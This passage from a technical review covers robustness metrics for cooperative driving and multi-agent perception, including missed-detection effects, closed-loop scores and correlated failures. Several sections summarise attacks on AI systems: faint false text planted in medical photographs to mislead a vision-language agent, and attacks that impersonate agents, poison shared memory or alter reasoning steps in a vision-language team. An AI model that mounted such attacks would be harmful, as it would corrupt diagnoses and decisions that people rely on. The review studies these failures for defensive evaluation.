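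Missed detections reduce observability, the degree to which the measurements determine the drone's position and velocity. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani compare the information available under attack with the information available when no detection is missing. For one direction of movement and $n$ frames spaced $T$ seconds apart, their ratio works out as

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left[1 + a_k(1 + k^2T^2)\right]}{\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left[2 + k^2T^2\right]}$$

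where $a_k$ is 1 if the detector finds the vehicle in frame $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The first 1 in the numerator comes from the velocity measurement, which the attack leaves alone. If the attack succeeds with probability $p$ in each frame, the expected ratio is $1 - p(1 - Q_0)$, where $Q_0$ is the ratio with no detections at all. Expected observability therefore falls in a straight line as the attack's success rate rises.

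The position error didn't follow that trend. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the intended and estimated separation, and the filter's own uncertainty summed over 1,000 steps. In the "short gaps" runs, a separate random draw at each step determined whether the detection was missed. In the "long gaps" runs, 200 draws covered the whole flight, so missed detections came in longer unbroken stretches.

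| Attack success rate | Error, short gaps (m) | Uncertainty, short gaps | Error, long gaps (m) | Uncertainty, long gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 | 41 | – | – |
| 20% | 0.08 | 57 | 0.06 | 88 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 75 | 0.10 | 213 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 125 | 0.11 | 294 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 232 | 0.12 | 586 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 1,985 | 0.32 | 3,613 |

With short gaps, losing 80% of the detections added only four centimetres to the error, because the filter bridged the gaps. At 95%, the error rose to more than two thirds of the intended separation. A detection score would have been very poor well before the formation had serious problems. Compared with short gaps at the same success rate, long gaps raised the filter's uncertainty by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. Their effect on the position error is less clear, since each row compares two single flights and the order reverses at 20% and 95%.

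Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani also tested false detections by adding ten false boxes around the vehicle, shifted by up to 15, 30, 45 or 75%, with slightly higher confidence than the real one. The error rose to between 0.12 and 0.25 metres, up to four times the error with no attack, but the filter's uncertainty stayed about the same, between 40 and 46. Loss of observability therefore explains the harm from missing detections but not from false ones.

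The ratio $Q$ would also make a poor robustness factor, because it depends on the length of the window. With no detections and frames 35 milliseconds apart, it is 0.49 over ten frames and 0.002 over 1,000, although the drone can't determine its position in either case. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani generated the false and missing detections by hand instead of altering images, so the experiments don't show how often a real attack would cause such errors.

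### Depth, duration, recovery and flicker

Average precision (AP) doesn't distinguish one long gap in detections from many short ones. If the evaluation ranks all boxes by confidence, shuffling the frames leaves the score unchanged. Measuring stability over time requires at least four other metrics.

Let $s_t$ be the share of nearby objects that the team detects in frame $t$, $c_t$ the same share on clean images, and $\theta$ the lowest acceptable value of $s_t/c_t$. Frames are $\Delta t$ seconds apart. For a single object, such as a pedestrian, $d_t$ is 1 if the team detects it and 0 if not. As an example, suppose there are 12 frames, taken at ten per second, and four objects near the car's path. The team detects all four on clean images. Glare affects frames 4 to 7.

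| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share detected, $s_t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian, $d_t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\theta = 0.75$, the four measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the loss | $\max_t\,(1 - s_t/c_t)$ | 0.75 |
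| Duration | $\Delta t \times$ longest run of frames with $s_t < \theta c_t$ | 0.5 s (frames 4–8) |
| Recovery time | $t_{\text{back}} - t_{\text{end}}$, from the last bad image to the first frame of lasting acceptable performance | 0.2 s (frames 7–9) |
| Flicker | $\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} \lvert d_t - d_{t-1} \rvert$ | 4/11, or 0.36 |

The team detects 73% of objects on average, nearly the same as a team that always misses one in four. But the first team failed for half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres.

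How long a gap may last depends on the task. The drones' filter could bridge short gaps, but a car about to hit someone has no time to wait. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an agent should work alone if sharing takes longer than the time it has to decide. Flicker matters because a planner may brake for a pedestrian in one frame and release the brakes in the next. Tracking software can reduce flicker by linking detections over time, but it reacts later to new objects if it waits for several detections.

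*Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* (2025) describes a competition track that gives equal weight to mean AP and a tracking score, which reflects how consistently a system maintains each object's identity over time. This rewards stability, but an average over a whole test doesn't show how long the worst gap lasted.

Comparing $s_t$ with $c_t$ frame by frame works only on recordings. Once the detections control the car, a late reaction leaves it in a different position than in the clean run, so the two runs no longer contain the same scene. A fixed criterion is then more useful, such as how long a pedestrian within stopping distance goes undetected.

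### Weather intensity and task difficulty

Benchmark builders grade image faults by severity, but a more severe fault does not always make the task harder. *SenseWeather* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised the intensity of rain, snow, dust and fog in ten steps, using ten fixed viewpoints in simulated scenes of docks, an island base and an oil refinery. Damage to the pixels almost always increased with intensity, but the accuracy of five detectors was only weakly related to intensity and often did not fall from one step to the next. The test used only ten viewpoints, and the simulated rain and snow changed the pixels much less than fog and dust did, which may explain part of the result.

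The same bad weather can also reduce accuracy on one task but not another. On a larger set of severely degraded images, a small vision-language model judged whether an object was present with 73.8% accuracy, compared with 73.5% on clear images. Its accuracy at identifying an object at a given location fell from 74.1% to 56.5%, so a single difficulty rating for those images would not describe both results.

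Detection and question answering are still perception tasks, so SenseWeather doesn't show how a robot would act. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, tested seven systems that steer a single robot through buildings. They recorded the share of runs that reached the goal, as well as success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{arrived}} \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

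Here $N$ is the total number of runs, but only runs that reached the goal add to the sum. For run $i$, $p_i$ is the length of the path taken and $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary has a success rate of 100% and an SPL of 0.5.

A small test on a real robot shows why both numbers matter. Two systems, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav, each reached the goal in 25 steps with clean images. Uni-NaVid failed when the images were dark and noisy, and again when frames were randomly blacked out. ETPNav still reached the goal in both cases but needed 50 and 52 steps, so its efficiency fell by about half. ETPNav also uses a depth camera, which these faults did not affect. But noise in depth readings cut the success rate of another system, VLFM, from 50% to zero, even though VLFM was the system least affected by image faults in simulation,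 where it kept 94% of its success rate on average.

Tests on simulated robot arms provide similar evidence. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies, which are models that turn images and a written instruction into movements, on 40 simulated tasks under 22 disturbances. AVA-VLA succeeded slightly more often than CogACT on clean runs (95.00% versus 94.00%), but less often under disturbance (49.67% versus 58.33%).

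The one-point lead on clean runs comes from two episodes out of 200, so the two policies were roughly level until the disturbances separated them. Only ten of the 22 disturbances are visual, and AVA-VLA retained the smallest share of its success when the data on the arm's own position were faulty (41.9%) or the instruction was altered (46.1%), so bad images may not be the main cause of the gap. The effect of blur also varied widely between policies. From the mildest to the strongest motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT's retention fell from 60.5% to 2.2%, while TBD-VLA's stayed near 68%.

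### Cooperative driving in closed loop

In an open-loop test, a system processes recorded images, so its output doesn't affect the images it receives next. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the system's decisions move the car, which changes what the cameras record next. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, used both and concluded that more errors in cooperative perception may lead to more driving violations. They also separately counted the objects that the ego agent detects alone but misses when it cooperates with other agents.

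Cooperation can improve driving, but better detection doesn't guarantee better driving. *CooperDrive* (2026) reports that, on real vehicles, shared detections let cars anticipate hazards earlier with no change to the planner. MDrive, a closed-loop benchmark that Coscoy and colleagues released in 2026, controls up to eight connected cars in one scene. *CoVLM-Bench* (2026) cites MDrive's finding that stronger cooperative perception need not improve planning. A survey, *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), describes MDrive's failure analyses as valuable because they distinguish gains due to shared perception from gains in planning.

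In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) quantify the same gap. They ran several systems on 85 simulated routes with a roadside unit near the car. To get the driving score, they multiplied the share of each route completed by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation, then averaged the results over all routes.

| System | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Infraction score | Pedestrian collisions per km | Vehicle collisions per km |
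|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDriving, nothing shared | 55.8 | 93.8 | 0.58 | 3.99 | 11.54 |
| F-Cooper | 50.8 | 93.5 | 0.54 | 6.40 | 9.59 |
| V2X-ViT | 52.0 | 85.9 | 0.59 | 7.91 | 6.57 |
| CoDriving | 59.1 | 96.3 | 0.61 | 4.21 | 9.11 |
| CoDriving, late fusion | 63.2 | 96.3 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 8.15 |
| TCP (one car alone) | 66.7 | 80.7 | 0.83 | 2.71 | 2.88 |
| CoSel | 70.7 | 88.7 | 0.79 | 3.04 | 1.45 |

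F-Cooper and V2X-ViT share features between agents, but both drove worse than CoDriving did without any sharing. V2X-ViT had far fewer collisions with vehicles but twice as many with pedestrians, and an overall AP would not show this difference.

One cause may be the way planners learn. Most imitate recorded expert driving, and in this benchmark's training data the car's own sensors could detect 97.7% of the 7,158 things that made the expert brake. The expert never braked for something ahead that only the roadside unit had detected. Training on such data does little to teach a planner to use shared information.

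CoSel therefore leaves the planner unchanged. It uses the shared detections to predict where other road users will go, and replaces the planner's chosen path and speed only if the predicted risk of collision is too high. It scored 62.9 with the car's own detections, and the roadside unit's detections raised the score to 70.7.

Li and colleagues also staged 72 short scenarios and erased every pedestrian from the car's camera images and laser scans, leaving the roadside unit as the only source of information about them. Scenarios with a collision rose from 17 to 19 for CoSel and from 19 to 32 for CoDriving, so CoSel kept 96% of its collision-free scenarios and CoDriving kept 75%. Both could use the roadside unit's information, so the difference lies largely in how they used it. CoSel also had a hand-written rule for walking pedestrians, without which it would have collided in 26 scenarios.

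Even a direct test of planning can be misleading if it is open-loop. In *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026), UniMM-V2X predicted the paths closest to the recorded ones, with an average error of 1.03 metres. In closed-loop testing, its driving score was 49.26, against 76.02 for the best system, AURORA. UniMM-V2X had been designed for recorded data and ran with AURORA's controller, which may have lowered its score.

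### Planners, rare crashes and cars that stop

Perception researchers object that a driving score measures much more than perception, and the CoSel results support them. Replacing CoSel's predictor with the assumption that everyone keeps a constant velocity lowered the score from 70.7 to 66.5, with the detector unchanged. That drop is more than half as large as the one from removing the roadside unit's detections. The score also depends on the choice of scenario. In nine of CoSel's 11 collisions with pedestrians who stepped out from behind an obstacle, the pedestrian entered the lane about a second after becoming visible. That left too little time for a full stop, so a better detector could have done little to prevent those collisions.

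Researchers can deal with much of this by keeping the planner, route and random seed fixed and changing only the images, as LIBERO-MOR does by matching each disturbed run to a clean one. The difference between the runs measures how much the bad images reduce that particular system's task success, and repeating the test with a second planner shows whether the result carries over. The planner's effect matters to passengers because they ride in the whole system, but a company that supplies only the detector still needs a detection score.

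Serious failures are also rare, which makes task scores noisy. CoSel gained 7.8 points from the roadside unit's detections, but even with 85 routes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 15.5. Staging dangerous situations produces more failures per hour of simulation. This measures the chance of a collision once a hazard has appeared, but estimating how often a fleet would crash in ordinary traffic also requires the statistics of rare failures.

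The third objection is that a car can avoid most collisions by staying still. TCP has the best infraction score in the table and the fewest collisions with pedestrians, but it got stuck or ran out of time on 41 of the 85 routes, compared with 18 for CoSel. The driving score also counts route completion, but this only partly solves the problem, because a car earns credit for the distance it covers before it gets stuck. TCP still has the second-highest driving score.

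Reporting the number of blocked routes separately exposes this problem, and so does including scenarios in which the vehicle should keep going. In eight of the 72 staged scenarios, a pedestrian was walking away along the pavement. CoSel took 13.9 seconds to complete these, compared with 13.8 for its planner alone and 15.1 for CoDriving, so its low collision count didn't come from slowing down for every pedestrian.

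## Whether several agents fail at the same time

Detection and driving scores rate the team as a whole, so they don't show whether the agents fail at the same time. A team of mediocre detectors can be very reliable if each extra camera adds independent evidence, but extra cameras that tend to miss the same objects add cost with little gain in reliability.

Redundancy works best when the cause of a miss affects only one agent. When a lorry hides a pedestrian from a car, a camera on a pole can often still see her, and a cracked lens impairs only one agent. In the CoSel tests, a roadside unit could still supply the positions of pedestrians whom the researchers had erased from the car's own sensor data.

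Several agents may fail at the same time because they usually run the same encoder with the same weights, and agents at one junction work in the same weather. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents with identical models and similar viewpoints can all miss the same occluded object, in which case cooperation doesn't help, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

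Suppose each of three agents misses an object with probability 0.1, and the team misses it only if all three do. With independent misses, the team's probability is 0.1³, or 0.001. Now suppose a fifth of each agent's misses have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a fog bank, while the rest remain independent. For $n$ agents, with miss probability $p$ and common share $\beta$, a simple common-cause model gives

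$$P(\text{all miss}) \approx \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^n$$

For three agents this is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205, which is 20 times the independent figure.

| Agents | All miss, independent | All miss, a fifth of misses in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0264 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0205 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0200 |

The first term of the formula doesn't depend on the number of agents, so adding agents can't bring a team of this kind below 0.02. Halving the common share to a tenth would bring a team of three down to 0.0107.

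The size of the penalty also depends on how the team combines its reports. If two of the three agents have to report an object before the team accepts it, the team misses it with probability 0.028 when misses are independent and about 0.038 with the common cause. A majority rule benefits less from independence, so it loses less when misses share a cause. The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause always affects every agent, while a low sun might blind only two of three cameras.

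### Counting joint failures

To estimate the dependence, a researcher can run each agent alone on the same scenes and count misses among the objects that all of them have in view. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two agents' miss rates and $p_{12}$ the share of objects that both miss. Independence predicts $p_{12} = p_1p_2$, so two natural measures of dependence are

$$\lambda = \frac{p_{12}}{p_1p_2}, \qquad \phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

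When misses are independent, the ratio $\lambda$ is 1 and the correlation $\phi$ is 0. If two agents each miss 100 of 1,000 objects, the expected number of joint misses is 10 under independence and about 26 under the common-cause model above. The common-cause result gives $\lambda = 2.6$ and $\phi = 0.18$. Reporting both measures helps because the maximum $\lambda$ depends on the error rates. Two agents that each miss half of all objects can't have a ratio above 2, even if they miss exactly the same objects.

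An average precision (AP) score can't replace this count. RCP-Bench's Global Interference scenario gives every agent the same fault, but the resulting AP doesn't show which objects each agent would have missed alone.

Joint misses can exceed the product of the agents' miss rates even when the agents share no fault, because some objects are harder to detect than others. If each agent misses 2% of easy objects and 18% of hard ones, and the two groups are equally common, each misses 10% overall. Both then miss 1.64% of objects, above the product of 1%, although their misses are independent within each group. Comparing objects at similar distances and in similar weather removes much of this effect. Video also inflates the count of joint misses. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian whom both agents miss for three seconds adds 30 joint misses from one event.

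Faulty labels can also make agents appear to fail at the same time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions to 37 language models, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, each model would have had to miss about 89% of all questions to produce that much overlap. Hard questions explain part of it, but the paper also found models agreeing on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. In a driving dataset, a box drawn around an object that no camera could detect would have the same effect.

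For agents that answer in words, it also matters whether their wrong answers match. A vote can outweigh scattered errors, but not an error that most of the voters share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, and calculates the share in which both are wrong and identical. If models $i$ and $j$ err independently at rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, the expected share is

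$$\frac{p_ip_j}{p_i+p_j-p_ip_j} \times h$$

where $h$ is the chance that two wrong answers match, estimated from other models.

### Causes of joint failure

A high count of joint failures doesn't identify the cause, but a comparison that changes one condition at a time can.

| Cause | How agents come to fail together | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weather or light | Fog or darkness hides an object from every camera | The same place in clear and bad weather |
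| Same model weights | Every copy lacks the same training examples | The same images with one agent's detector replaced |
| Similar viewpoints | One obstacle blocks several lines of sight | Pairs of agents close together and far apart |
| Shared object in the scene | Several cameras record the same misleading sign or printed pattern | The scene with and without the object |
| Accepted errors | One agent repeats another's false report | Each agent's answer before and after it reads the messages |

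Errors that one agent accepts from another appear only after the agents communicate, so counting each agent's misses in isolation can't detect them. Tests of a vision-language team therefore need to count errors both before and after the agents exchange messages.

### Fault coupling in a medical vision agent

In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) measured how often two parts of one system fail together when both depend on the same altered photograph. Their agent classifies skin lesions as cancer or non-cancer. A retrieval tool finds the five most similar reference images and takes the majority label. A vision-language model then examines the photograph and the tool's results and gives its own answer.

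The attack adds faint text to the lesion that contradicts the true diagnosis, such as "benign lesion, no malignancy". Its effect depends on whether the tool shrinks the whole photograph before searching or crops to the lesion first. In one example, shrinking first leaves the letters about 2.6 pixels high, too small for the tool's encoder to read, while cropping first leaves them 9.1 pixels high. The expected values in the table are calculated from the published error rates.

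| | Whole image | Cropped first |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels wrong, share of all cases | 35% | 55% |
| Expected if independent | about 31% | 43–44% |
| Both channels wrong, share of cases with any error | 43% | 71% |
| Expected if independent | about 37% | 47–50% |
| Errors that a disagreement check can catch | 57% | 29% |

With the whole image, joint errors are only slightly more common than expected by chance. The tool is wrong in about 43% of cases and the model in 73%, so both would often be wrong even if their errors were independent. Cropping first raises the joint error rate from 35% to 55%, but more than half of that increase comes from higher individual error rates. The excess over chance grows from about four points to 11 or 12, which is clear evidence of dependence, though weaker than the full 20-point rise would be.

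Because there are only two labels, two channels that are both wrong must give the same answer, so a check for disagreement never catches a joint failure. More specific diagnoses would allow two wrong answers to differ, but Paul and colleagues didn't test that. The same problem affects consensus defences, which treat agreement as a sign that a report is genuine.

Removing the retrieved images from the vision-language model's input lowered joint errors from 55% to 38% with cropping and from 35% to 28% without it. Some of the joint errors therefore came from the tool's mistake carrying over to the model. The remaining joint errors are consistent with both channels reading the same false text, although some would coincide by chance.

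Blur and image compression also lowered accuracy, but the tool-using agent did not detectably amplify the damage compared with a model working alone. These results are therefore evidence about readable false text and don't show that fog would couple the channels in the same way. The test also concerns two channels of one agent using the same photograph, rather than two machines with their own cameras. The order effect recurred on images from a second institution, with joint errors of 49% and 31%. Both vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B, are small, and the Qwen developers have since released the Qwen3.5 series.

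### Attacks on a team of vision-language agents

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, attacked a larger team, in which a master agent assigned work to six specialised agents with 13 tools between them. The team answered questions about images, using 5,984 image-question pairs from the GQA dataset. Perception attacks changed the image, the question or both. Communication attacks impersonated agents, made them wait for one another, or put false information into shared memory or prompts. Reasoning attacks altered intermediate steps, tools or the agents' roles.

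An attack succeeds if the team wrongly answers a question it had answered correctly before. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack at each point for teams using ReAct, a method in which agents alternate between reasoning and acting.

| Model | Perception (%) | Communication (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.8 | 65.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.7 | 59.8 | 73.2 |
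| GLM-4V-Plus | 53.7 | 62.2 | 72.0 |
| o1-mini | 46.3 | 51.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 43.2 | 49.0 | 65.0 |

GPT-4o resisted best, but the strongest attack still overturned about two thirds of its correct answers. Developers have since replaced all five models (OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, for example), so the percentages are out of date for current systems, although the attacks exploit the links between agents as well as the model. The attacks' success also depended on how the team organised its reasoning. With GPT-4o, altering intermediate steps succeeded in 65.0% of cases under ReAct but 48.7% under Plan-and-Solve, in which agents plan before acting.

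Zhou and colleagues also classified errors as systemic if several agents gave the same or mutually consistent wrong outputs, and local if the error stayed with one agent. Systemic errors made up 58.8% of failures after perception attacks and 58.4% after reasoning attacks. After communication attacks, the two kinds were nearly equal, at 49.8% systemic and 48.6% local.

These shares show that agents often ended up wrong together, but not that an error spread from one agent to the next. Agents can be wrong together without such spread, because a perception attack changes the input before the agents coordinate, and some communication attacks insert the same false statement into several prompts at once. Without each agent's own error rate, we also can't calculate how many joint errors to expect by chance.

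### The same error given to one agent or to all

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that gave a factual error either to one agent in a text-only team or to every agent that read the shared task. The experiment used questions that require facts from several documents, six ways of organising a team, and three models: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B.

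Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. The teams absorbed most isolated errors, as the case for redundancy predicts. Qwen3.5-122B, a newer and larger model, had the highest accuracy without errors in every configuration, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when all agents received the error. The result doesn't carry over directly to cameras, because a false sentence is easier to copy exactly than a blurred view, and giving an error to every agent also puts more false material into the system.

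The damage also depended on the team's structure. With Qwen2.5-14B, the shared error lowered accuracy from 0.38 to 0.08 when the agents formed a mesh, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 when they worked in rounds of feedback. Yu and colleagues predicted such differences by measuring how each agent passes on errors and combining those measurements along the team's connections. Averaged over the three models, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed effects, compared with 0.47 for a prediction that went directly from the initial error to the final output.

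### Hallucinations that grow from turn to turn

In long exchanges between vision-language agents, one agent's error can spread to the others. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied hallucinations, which are false statements about what an image contains. After one agent makes such a statement, the next reads it along with the image, and later agents increasingly treat the earlier text as evidence.

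They measured the share of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's attention that went to image tokens, the pieces of the encoded picture, as the number of turns grew. The average share fell from 0.165 at the start to 0.099 at the tenth turn and 0.063 at the twentieth, a 62% drop. Meanwhile, attention to instructions, which include the text of earlier agents, rose. The untreated teams' performance began to decline by the fifth turn, and at the twentieth it was worse than that of a single agent.

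The measurements are consistent with text displacing the image, but they don't prove that falling attention caused the errors. The models were LLaVA and Qwen2 or Qwen2.5 vision models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, so attention to the image may fall more slowly in newer generations.

### Different models and different viewpoints

Evidence from language models suggests that replacing some copies of a detector with a different model will reduce the errors caused by shared weights less than the number of suppliers implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered incorrectly. One pair, from Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions, though the paper found no publicly stated link between the two. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, so replacing weak agents with strong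 ones may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

Paul and colleagues found a similar overlap in vision. The false text shifted the image representations of all three encoders they tested towards its meaning, with scores of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.27 on a scale where 0 means no effect. The encoders had different training data but belonged to the same broad family. Paul and colleagues also cite an earlier medical study in which using a second copy of the model as a supervisor failed to solve the problem for three of the four models tested.

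A second viewpoint can help when an obstacle or glare causes the miss, or when the object is distant, since most distant objects in EMIFF's data were closer to the roadside camera. But a second viewpoint doesn't make a street brighter at night, and a large misleading sign may face both cameras. None of these experiments counted joint misses while varying the angle between agents, so the share of failures a second viewpoint would remove is unknown.

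Software repairs have limits too, as AgentNorm's lost advantage under a shared fault showed.

### Radar beside cameras

A sensor that uses a different physical principle could stay useful in fog that blinds every camera. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) simulated connected vehicles with a LiDAR-camera system and replaced the LiDAR with a radar that measures position in three dimensions and speed towards or away from the sensor. They then added a step that uses the speed readings to emphasise moving objects. They trained all versions in clear weather. The scores below are AP@0.5 in light traffic.

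| Weather | LiDAR and camera | Radar and camera | Radar and camera, with speed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 67.37 | 60.64 | 64.81 |
| Heavy rain | 65.27 | 59.11 | 63.91 |
| Fog | 32.97 | 60.84 | 65.12 |
| Fog and rain | 28.05 | 59.72 | 65.00 |

The full radar system scored 32 points more than the LiDAR system in fog, and switching sensors alone accounted for 28 of those points. But the LiDAR system scored higher in clear weather and heavy rain, particularly in dense traffic. In dense traffic and clear weather, it scored 61.97, compared with 54.50 for the full radar system.

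Yazgan and colleagues assumed that radar would remain stable in fog. They simulated weather damage to the camera and LiDAR data but left the radar data unchanged, because earlier studies had found little effect and no validated model of radar degradation existed. The experiment therefore shows how much a team gains if radar keeps working when the other sensors degrade, but not how often that happens. It also leaves out radar reflections and sensor noise, which could make several vehicles fail together if they all carried the same radar.

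A test on real recordings from single trucks with LiDAR and radar but no cameras gave less clear results. In fog, LiDAR alone scored 25.82, and simply adding radar lowered the score to 24.52. The version with the speed features and several past radar frames reached 33.80. Radar can therefore help in real fog, but only if the network is designed to use it well.

### Passing image tokens instead of sentences

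Yu, Xu and colleagues tried to stop hallucinations from spreading by changing what the agents send one another. Their method, ViF, selects a small set of image tokens for which attention rises to a single peak and then falls across the model's middle layers. ViF passes these tokens to the next agent along with the text, and shifts some of the model's attention back to the image.

With LLaVA-NeXT-7B and agents connected in a ring, ViF lowered the researchers' own measure of how much hallucinations grow from 29.1 to 17.0 on a test of whether objects are present in an image. The ordinary score on that test rose from 91.0 to 93.3. Without the attention adjustment, it rose only to 91.9, so the tokens accounted for only part of the improvement. Across four ways of connecting the agents, the hallucination score fell by 34 to 40%. With ViF, performance also kept improving as the number of turns grew.

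Five existing methods for reducing hallucinations in single models did worse in the same ring, lowering average performance on the ordinary scores by 0.5 to 2.6% compared with no treatment. This supports the view that errors passed between agents need a separate remedy.

ViF gives later agents better access to the original picture, but it can't restore anything the picture has lost. If fog has hidden a pedestrian or an attacker has written false text on a sign, the image tokens will carry that damage to the next agent. The tests used standard benchmark images, none deliberately degraded, so ViF's effect on a team with bad cameras is still unmeasured.

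## Whether one robustness factor can combine these measures

A city choosing between two fleets, or a regulator deciding whether to allow one on the road, has to reach a single decision from several measures: retention, task success, the score under attack and the share of cooperation gain kept. Combining these into one robustness factor would simplify the decision, because buyers could rank systems by it and regulators could set a minimum. Engineers could also check whether a new software version had raised it.

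A single robustness factor can hide the fact that one measure improved a lot while another barely changed. When Du and colleagues combined both of their training changes with recomputed statistics, CoBEVT's mean AP@0.5 on corrupted images rose from 15.91 to 32.55, but the harm from corrupted collaborators barely fell. An average of the two would look like a large gain in robustness, even though a car with clean cameras would still have done better alone than with corrupted collaborators.

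Requiring a team to meet a minimum on every measure also gives a yes-or-no decision, without combining the measures into a single number. The dispute is therefore about whether good performance on one measure should make up for poor performance on another.

### Single scores already in use

"Robustness factor" has no agreed definition, but several existing scores do a similar job. A general one comes from tests of software agents that browse the web, handle files and serve customers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide an agent's accuracy under a disturbance by its normal accuracy, cap the ratio at 1 and average over three kinds of disturbance:

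$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Rob}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_k}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

Princeton University's *Methodology*, which sets the rules for a public leaderboard, tests robustness to failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. It measures the share of normal performance that an agent keeps under each disturbance, up to a cap, and gives the three results equal weight.

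The leaderboard has the same weakness that relative measures showed with cameras, which is that a less accurate system can score higher. In Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, which covers a test of general assistants, the agent with the top robustness score of 0.98 completes 37.8% of its tasks. The most accurate agent completes 74.7% and scores 0.95. Under disturbance, the first would complete about 37% of tasks and the second about 71%.

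Rabanser and colleagues also average robustness with consistency and predictability to get an overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look good on average. Their separate safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so it still blends frequency with severity. An agent with a severe violation (weight 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a minor one (weight 0.25) in 4%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of such agents are benign but some are catastrophic, which is when this blending misleads most.

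Vehicle-sensor benchmarks also use single scores, but the same name can refer to different measures. *Robo3D* (2023), a LiDAR benchmark, ranks models mainly by mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors with those of a reference model. A review, *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), describes another LiDAR benchmark that uses the same name for the number of accuracy points lost. A score of 100 therefore means that a model's errors match the reference model's in *Robo3D*, but that the model has lost all its accuracy in the other benchmark.

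*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by vision-language models, describes two scores that combine different kinds of quantities. The first is a safety score that adds terms for perception, planning and execution, with adjustable weights. The second, CostNav, subtracts the cost of collisions, spilled cargo and delays from the revenue a robot earns.

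The best argument for a single number is that money puts different outcomes, such as a scraped bumper and a late delivery, on a common scale. If an operator knew the cost of every outcome and how often it would occur, the expected cost would be the right basis for many decisions. But for a team of cars, the operator would have to put a price on an injured pedestrian and estimate how often each fault and each attack would occur.

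### Four faults and four ways to combine them

The AttFuse results of Wang and colleagues show how much the method of combination matters. The team scored 56.81 AP@0.5 without camera faults, and the ego agent alone scored 38.31. The table gives the team's scores when only the collaborators' cameras had a severity-5 fault.

| Fault | AP@0.5 | Retention | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 37.25 | 0.66 | −0.06 |
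| Motion blur | 36.48 | 0.64 | −0.10 |
| Brightness | 42.37 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Occlusion | 39.92 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Let $m_c$ be either measure under condition $c$, and let $w_c$ be the weight of that condition, with all weights adding up to 1. The weighted mean, the minimum and the mean of the worst tail are

$$\bar{m} = \sum_c w_c m_c, \qquad m_{\min} = \min_c m_c, \qquad T_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_c v_c m_c$$

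The tail mean $T_\alpha$ averages only the worst share $\alpha$ of conditions. We find $v_c$ by sorting the conditions from worst to best and taking their weights in that order until they add up to $\alpha$, using only part of the last weight if necessary. $T_\alpha$ is the weighted mean when $\alpha$ is 1 and the minimum when $\alpha$ is very small.

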